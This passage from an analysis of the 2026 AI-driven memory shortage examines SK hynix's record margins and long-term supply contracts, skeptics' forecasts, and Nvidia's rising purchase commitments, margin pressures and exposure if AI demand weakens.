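| First quarter of 2026 | 52.6 | 37.6 | 72% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 79.3 | 60.5 | 76% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 104.6 | 83.3 | 80% |

SK hynix earned more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its net profit was 39.8 trillion won (SK hynix, 2026), much lower than its operating profit, mainly because its investments lost value and exchange rates moved against it.

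Memory makers earn high profits in every boom, so profits alone don't show that the cycle has ended. Forecasts of supply and demand are a stronger argument. SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030 because new factories take years to build and each new manufacturing process is harder than the last. It also argues that more factories won't bring a proportional increase in supply, because HBM takes up so much of their capacity. For demand, the company cited a market research forecast that cloud providers' capital spending will grow more than 60 percent in 2027 and that the market for AI data center infrastructure will grow about 40 percent a year through 2030, nearly quadrupling in four years.

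Chief executive Kwak Noh-Jung said the contracts were giving SK hynix a clearer view of demand and a steadier basis for profit. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, likewise wrote that memory was shifting from a boom-and-bust business to a contracted one, though only "for now".

In *배터리의 LTA와 무엇이 다른가…AI가 바꾼 메모리 공급계약*, 박 (2026) reports a more modest claim by Han Dong-hee, an analyst at SK Securities, that LTAs will raise profits in bad years but not in the best ones. Even if LTAs cover 40 to 50 percent of output, the market will still set the price of the rest, so on this view the cycle will continue with less damaging downturns.

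虎嗅网 tested a similar idea and concluded that memory makers could have avoided the heavy losses of 2009, 2016 and 2023 if contracts had protected half their revenue. In 2023, SK hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won on revenue of 32.8 trillion. By a rough calculation, contracts covering half of those sales would have needed minimum prices about 47 percent above the market price to eliminate the loss.

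Customers might not have paid that much extra. In the invented contract, the minimum price of 80 is 47 percent above a market price of about 54, and at that market price a customer would save money by breaking the contract. If every contract customer had done so, and SK hynix had kept their deposits and resold the memory at the market price, the deposits would have brought in about 6 trillion won and cut the loss to around 1.7 trillion. Contracts would have helped a great deal even if customers had broken them, as long as SK hynix could find other buyers. That would have been difficult in 2023, when the market already had too much memory.

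### The skeptics' case

Jim Handy's warning that memory prices could return to 2024 levels is mainly about demand. He told Lee that companies such as Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI were spending roughly 40 percent of their revenue on capital projects, which they can sustain only if demand for AI keeps growing fast. He thinks memory is scarce because makers planned today's production about two years ago and underestimated demand. He says gross margins could fall from above 80 percent to near zero in about two quarters if this cycle follows earlier ones.

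The two parts of that forecast aren't very consistent. SK hynix's gross margin in 2024 was 48 percent, so a return to 2024 prices would cut the margin sharply but probably not to zero. At a gross margin of 80 percent, production costs are 20 percent of the price, so the price would have to fall by 80 percent to wipe out the margin. Micron's chief executive recalled that big customers pushed the price of a memory chip from about $30 to $10 in the last bust. The same two-thirds fall today would leave SK hynix with a gross margin of 40 percent if its costs stayed the same. In practice the margin would be lower, because a factory running below capacity spreads its fixed costs over fewer chips. Handy could still be right about the direction and speed of the fall.

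Yu argued in July that the Yongin factory and expansion by Samsung, Micron and Chinese makers would erode memory makers' pricing power in 2027 and 2028 and end the boom. SK hynix, by contrast, forecasts a shortage until 2030. Yu's estimate for Yongin works out to about 12 percent more capacity a year over four years, while SK hynix expects the DRAM market to grow by about 25 percent in 2027. Yongin alone would therefore not create a glut if demand held up. For Yu to be right, rivals would also have to add a lot of capacity, or demand would have to grow more slowly than SK hynix expects.

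Both forecasts would be less worrying for SK hynix if its customers had to honor their contracts, but other chipmakers have a poor record of enforcing theirs. In *存储的风险*, 龙 summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of the long-term contracts that chipmakers signed during the pandemic shortage. When the shortage turned into a glut, customers renegotiated or postponed many of them. The American company Microchip Technology started a program of long-term customer commitments in 2021 and dropped it a few years later. Its chief executive, Steve Sanghi, said the company would not force customers to buy anything they didn't need.

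Microchip is an imperfect precedent because it makes small control processors, not memory, and memory makers were still selling mostly on short contracts at the time. But the reasons for its leniency also apply to memory. If SK hynix forced a cloud company to take chips it couldn't use, the customer would store them and order less the following year, and might move its business to a more flexible rival.

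South Korea's battery makers are another warning. LG Energy Solution lost a 9.6 trillion won supply contract with Ford when demand for electric cars slowed. Noh Geun-chang, head of research at Hyundai Motor Securities, argues that memory is safer because car sales depend on consumers, while large companies decide on data centers years ahead. This may make AI memory demand steadier from month to month, but cloud companies also need paying customers for what they build and can cancel later phases of a project.

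The contracts could even make a bust worse. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in its annual economic report that shortages encourage AI suppliers and buyers to lock in future capacity through long contracts. It said these contracts can worsen overinvestment and leave companies more exposed if demand is weaker than expected. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron are all planning factories based on such contracts, some with the same cloud companies. Having 14 customers doesn't spread the risk much if their orders all depend on AI spending. Nvidia's orders do too, so if it is one of the 14, it would probably want to renegotiate at the same time as the others.

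## Nvidia's purchase commitments and the cost of memory

Nvidia hasn't published a contract with any memory maker, but each quarter it tells investors the total it has committed to pay its suppliers for purchases and to reserve capacity. That total more than tripled between April and October 2026, and Nvidia attributes the largest jump mainly to memory.

### What Nvidia has promised to pay

| End of | Supply commitments | Rise in the quarter |
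|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $45 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $24 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $160 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $111 billion |

The October 2025 total comes from Fortune (2026), and the January total comes from Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* gives the April and July totals. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports the latest total.

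Nvidia's sales also grew quickly, but much more slowly than its purchase commitments. In October 2025 the commitments equaled about 3.3 quarters of Nvidia's cost of goods sold at the time. A year later they equaled more than 13 quarters, even though the quarterly cost was much larger by then.

Nvidia's fiscal years end in January. In its July commentary, it divided the $279 billion by the year in which payments fall due:

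| Period | Payments due |
|---|---|
| August 2026 to January 2027 | $92 billion |
| February 2027 to January 2028 | $87 billion |
| February 2028 to January 2029 | $88 billion |
| February 2029 to January 2030 | $6 billion |
| February 2030 to January 2031 | $5 billion |
| Later | $1 billion |

About 96 percent of Nvidia's purchase commitments were due within two and a half years. If Nvidia had signed five-year memory contracts with fixed amounts, large payments would have continued into 2031. So in July, either its firm orders covered only the next two and a half years, or the later years of longer contracts had no fixed price and Nvidia left them out of the table. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that in November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said the company's supply agreements ran through the end of the decade.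 She could have meant either new contracts or old ones whose later years had no price yet.

The $92 billion due by January 2027 is also more than Nvidia needs for the machines it will sell in that time. Its results and forecasts imply a cost of goods of about $66 billion for those six months. The remaining $26 billion or so probably pays for inventory and for capacity that Nvidia will use later.

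### How much of it is memory

Nvidia's total supply commitments rose by $160 billion between April and July, from $119 billion to $279 billion. Nvidia described the increase as "primarily related to the procurement of memory" but gave no figure for memory alone. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* treats the increase as a memory total in its headline.

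If "primarily" means more than half, memory accounted for at least $80 billion of the increase. Some of the earlier $119 billion was presumably for memory too, so the total for memory could be well above or below $160 billion. The rest goes to TSMC and to companies that package chips and assemble servers.

Nvidia doesn't publish SK hynix's share, and nothing it has disclosed would let an outsider divide the memory orders among the three makers.

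Nvidia announced the partnership with SK hynix in June, and in the same quarter it promised its suppliers tens of billions of dollars for memory. The timing suggests the two may be connected, and the commitments are better evidence of firm memory orders than anything in the June press release. But some or all of the new orders could have gone to Samsung and Micron, and Nvidia could have placed any orders with SK hynix under contracts unrelated to the partnership.

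The purchase commitments reported in November totaled $390 billion for all parts from all suppliers, about as much as the probable memory portion of the $500 billion plan with SK Group. Most of that plan was therefore still not a firm order with a fixed price.

### The effect on Nvidia's profit

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.9 percent for the quarter that ended in October, leaving out a few minor costs. For the quarter ending in January 2027, it forecast 71 to 72 percent on revenue of about $130 billion, according to the press release carried in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). At the middle of that range, the lower margin costs Nvidia

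$130 billion × (74.9% − 71.5%) = $4.4 billion

in one quarter. The cost at the ends of the range would be $3.8 billion and $5.1 billion. Nvidia may also be cautious, since in August it forecast 74 percent for the October quarter and then did almost a point better.

Nvidia's total gross profit would still rise, from about $87 billion to $93 billion, but the January quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Gross profit per week would stay at about $6.6 to $6.7 billion, an unusual pause in growth for a company whose revenue has doubled in the past year.

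On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Kress blamed the fall in margins on "extreme pricing conditions in memory". She said memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would keep rising. She expected margins to be lowest in the January quarter and to settle at 72 to 73 percent in the following fiscal year, when Nvidia's own price increases took effect. Nvidia was apparently delivering machines at prices it had agreed with customers before memory became so expensive. New products also tend to cost more to make at first, so Vera Rubin's growing share of sales may explain some of the fall.

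Nvidia's customers will bear much of the cost from February 2027. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that customers had received notice that AI server prices would rise because of memory, in some cases by more than 15 percent. A product that sells for $100 at a 71.5 percent margin costs Nvidia $28.50. If Nvidia's costs stopped rising, it could reach a 72.5 percent margin by raising the price to $103.60. If it raised the price to $115 and earned only 72.5 percent, its cost must have risen another 11 percent, to about $31.60. Not every product will get the largest increase, but Nvidia seems to assume in its forecast that memory prices will keep rising.

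The forecast could also change. In *英伟达财报电话会*, a report by the Chinese news service Cailian Press on the November call, 刘 (2026) writes that Nvidia was confident in its prices but did not rule out adjusting them if competition required it.

### Who holds the bargaining power

SK hynix now keeps a larger share of its revenue as operating profit than Nvidia does:

| Quarter of 2026 | SK hynix's operating margin | Nvidia's operating margin |
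|---|---|---|
| First | 72% | 66% |
| Second | 76% | 66% |
| Third | 80% | 67% |
| Fourth | No figure yet | About 63% (from its forecast) |

Nvidia's quarters end about four weeks after SK hynix's, and its margins follow from its published results.

These margins show that memory makers can charge very high prices, but not that Nvidia in particular is overpaying. SK hynix's margin covers all its customers, and the company says HBM was less profitable than ordinary DRAM in 2026. Nvidia probably got better terms on HBM than most companies got on server memory. Its advantage will shrink in 2027, when SK hynix expects new HBM prices to close much of the gap.

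Nvidia has a strong reason to accept those prices, because a GPU's memory costs far less than the revenue Nvidia could lose without it. For a planned campus in Ohio, Nvidia estimated that about 1.5 million GPUs would bring in $150–200 billion, or $100,000 to $133,000 for each GPU and the equipment around it. At the 2025 price, the HBM on a Rubin GPU would cost about $3,400. If the price tripled, it would cost about $10,200, or about a tenth of that revenue at most.

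Across the whole company, short supply would also cost Nvidia more than lower margins. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in the next fiscal year but that supply would allow growth of about 70 percent. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* put 70 percent growth at close to $700 billion in revenue, so each 10 points of growth are worth about $41 billion. On those figures, the supply limits would cost Nvidia more than $120 billion in sales, or about $90 billion in gross profit, while the expected fall in margin from 75 to 72.5 percent would cost about $18 billion. Memory isn't the only thing in short supply, and Fortune (2026) quotes Huang, then chief executive, as saying that "our entire supply chain is challenged". Even so, the figures help explain why Nvidia would rather pay too much for memory than have too little.

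In November, with more supply available, Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75 percent. So Nvidia has secured much of the memory it wanted, but at prices that favor the memory makers. It also has a strong position with its own customers, who are about to pay more.

The more memory Nvidia had already agreed to buy, and the higher the minimum price, the less it would gain if memory became plentiful. The commitments that secure its supply in 2027 would leave it less free to buy cheaper memory in 2028.

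### Does Nvidia's buying shut out rivals?

*Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* (Tom's Hardware, November 16) argues that Nvidia's aggressive purchasing effectively denies rivals enough production capacity at TSMC and other suppliers. It adds that before he left, Huang had apparently begun to doubt that Nvidia could sustain the strategy.

Nvidia's supply commitments rose by almost $250 billion in a single quarter, mostly for memory, according to a figure attributed to SemiAnalysis. In Nvidia's own figures, the largest quarterly rise was $160 billion. The commitments rose by $229 billion over the three quarters from October 2025 to July 2026, which may be where the larger number comes from.

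The basic logic of the charge is sound for the next year or two. Memory makers can't add much capacity quickly, so each stack Nvidia reserves leaves one fewer for AMD or Broadcom to buy. Nvidia also earns so much on each GPU that it can afford to outbid rivals with thinner margins.

Nvidia doesn't seem to be buying memory just to keep it from others, since that would probably cause unused parts to pile up. Its inventory grew from $19.8 billion in October 2025 to $31.6 billion in July 2026, but both amounts equal about 1.3 quarters of its cost of goods at the time, so Nvidia was turning parts into products about as fast as before. It could still be reserving more memory than it needs for later years, which wouldn't show up in inventory yet.

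Rivals have also secured memory, including through Samsung's large agreement with Broadcom. The three memory makers have good reasons to keep selling to them, because a maker that supplied only Nvidia would lose its bargaining power. The size of the effect is uncertain, because nobody outside these companies knows how many more chips rivals would have built with more HBM.

Defenders of large advance orders usually argue that the orders pay for new factories, which eventually help everyone. Nvidia's suppliers outside memory offer some evidence for this. On November 17, Nvidia announced an agreement under which the Taiwanese company Kinsus will increase its capacity to make substrates, the small circuit boards beneath packaged chips. Kinsus plans to begin production in the second half of 2027 and reach the full increase in the third quarter of 2028. It is unlikely to have planned such an expansion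 without a committed customer.

Kinsus is expanding the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Nvidia's rivals would benefit only indirectly, if Nvidia needed less from other substrate makers.

The defense is weaker for memory in the short run. About $179 billion of the July commitments, nearly two-thirds, fell due before February 2028, but a memory factory begun in 2026 won't produce much until 2029 at the earliest. Most of that money therefore buys output from factories that already exist or are nearly finished, and Nvidia competes directly with other buyers for that output. The orders do give memory makers the profits and confidence to build more, and Kress said Nvidia was working with all three to increase capacity. Rivals may eventually benefit from the extra factories, but not in 2027 or 2028.

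### What other buyers pay

SK hynix's average DRAM price rose by about 65 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and by 25 to 30 percent in each of the next two quarters. By the third quarter, the average price was 2.6 to 2.8 times what it had been at the end of 2025.

At the 2025 average price of $0.349 per gigabit, the DRAM in a PC with 16 GB of memory cost about $45. At 2.6 to 2.8 times that price, it would cost $115 to $125. This is a rough estimate of what a PC maker pays for the chips. Retail prices also depend on the cost of the module, the shop's margin and how much old stock is left. An extra $70 to $80 matters much more for a cheap laptop than for an expensive one.

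Nvidia reported that high memory and system prices "tempered" its sales for consumer PCs in the quarter to July. Nvidia is a very large memory buyer and still couldn't shield these customers from higher prices, so smaller companies that sell PCs and phones probably have a harder time. Long-term contracts make it harder still by leaving less memory for companies that buy from quarter to quarter.

Worldwide DRAM revenue rose 24.5 percent from the second quarter to the third, according to TrendForce. If prices at Samsung and Micron rose about as much as SK hynix's, the industry shipped roughly the same amount of memory and charged about 25 percent more for it. SK hynix increased its shipments, so a competitor's may have fallen.

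Nvidia alone can't account for most of this. The three largest makers had about $168 billion in DRAM revenue that quarter, while Nvidia's cost of goods sold in its own October quarter was about $29 billion, including processors, packaging and assembly. Even if Nvidia had spent all of that on DRAM, it would have made up about 17 percent of the three makers' DRAM revenue. Nvidia may have paid for additional memory in advance, but other companies clearly bought most of the world's DRAM.

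Some of the largest of these buyers are cloud companies, which need ordinary server memory as well as Nvidia's machines. Kress acknowledged in August that the AI buildout was causing much of the scarcity. The buildout explains the scarcity better than Nvidia's contracts do, because the cloud companies would still want the memory if they bought AI chips from someone else.

Companies that rent GPUs are paying more too. 刘 reports that Kress said in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper GPUs were paying up to twice the original price, and that rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60 percent since its launch. Strong demand explains much of this, since the Hopper GPUs already had their memory when memory prices jumped. But the price of AI-generated tokens had fallen by almost 60 percent since May. More efficient models and software had apparently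 outweighed the higher cost of hardware, so the memory shortage has hurt computer buyers more visibly than users of AI services.

### If AI demand fell

Nvidia's supply commitments are the largest part of what it has promised to pay, but there are others. These are the amounts it listed in its July commentary, including guarantees it signed in August:

| Obligation | Amount | What a fall in demand would do |
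|---|---|---|
| Supply and capacity | $279 billion | Leave Nvidia paying for parts it can't sell |
| Cloud services and data centers for its own use | $54 billion | Leave Nvidia paying for more computing than it needs |
| Equity investments | $25 billion | Reduce the value of the shares |
| Capital spending | $8 billion | Little, except on projects Nvidia no longer needs |
| AI cloud capacity and data centers for others | $56 billion | Leave Nvidia paying for space nobody rents |
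| Guarantees, at most | $108.5 billion | Make Nvidia pay if customers default |

The total is about $530 billion, the figure in the Tom's Hardware headline. Guarantees make up only about a fifth of it, and they would not all come due at once. The largest guarantee takes effect in phases from fiscal 2029, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent. By November, supply commitments had grown to $390 billion and guarantees to $118 billion.

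How far would sales have to fall before Nvidia had bought too much? In July it owed $87 billion for the fiscal year from February 2027 to January 2028. At a gross margin of 72.5 percent, Nvidia spends 27.5 cents on each dollar of sales, so those purchases would support revenue of

$87 billion / 0.275 = $316 billion

Based on the July figures, Nvidia's sales could fall about 25 percent short of the $424 billion it expects for the current fiscal year before it had more parts than it needed.

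The commitments Nvidia added by October leave it much less room for weak sales. If half of the $111 billion increase falls due in the same year, Nvidia would need revenue of about $520 billion to use everything it had ordered, which would require sales to grow by more than a fifth. It forecasts growth of 75 percent, so it still has a large margin for error, but a single year of flat sales, rather than a collapse, would now be enough to leave it with a surplus.

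This calculation assumes that Nvidia pays for parts in the year it sells them and orders every part in the right proportion. In practice it might run out of processors while it still had plenty of memory, or the reverse. Nvidia could keep or resell ordinary DRAM and LPDDR fairly easily, but HBM4 would be much harder, because Nvidia would want newer memory for its next GPUs and few other companies could use stacks made to its requirements.

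Nvidia has already taken a loss on excess inventory and purchase commitments, though for only one product in one country. In early 2025, the US government began requiring licenses to export the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China. The company took a $4.5 billion charge, according to excerpts from its filings reproduced on *Wiki/Primary documents*, an anonymous website. Its gross margin that quarter fell to about 60 percent; without the charge, it would have been roughly 71 percent.

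A loss of 10 percent on the present supply commitments would be $39 billion, about half of Nvidia's operating profit in the October quarter. The company could absorb that easily today. In a slump, its profits would be lower, and its investments and guarantees could also lose money. Kress responded that the commitments support orders customers have already placed. Amazon's cloud business, for example, is deploying another 2 million GPUs by July 2028. How much these orders protect Nvidia depends on whether customers can cancel or delay them.

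Nvidia might not have to pay for everything it ordered. It didn't include cancellation terms in its commentary, and its suppliers might agree to renegotiate, as other chipmakers did after the pandemic shortage. Any savings for Nvidia would reduce the revenue that SK hynix or another supplier had been counting on to pay for its factories.
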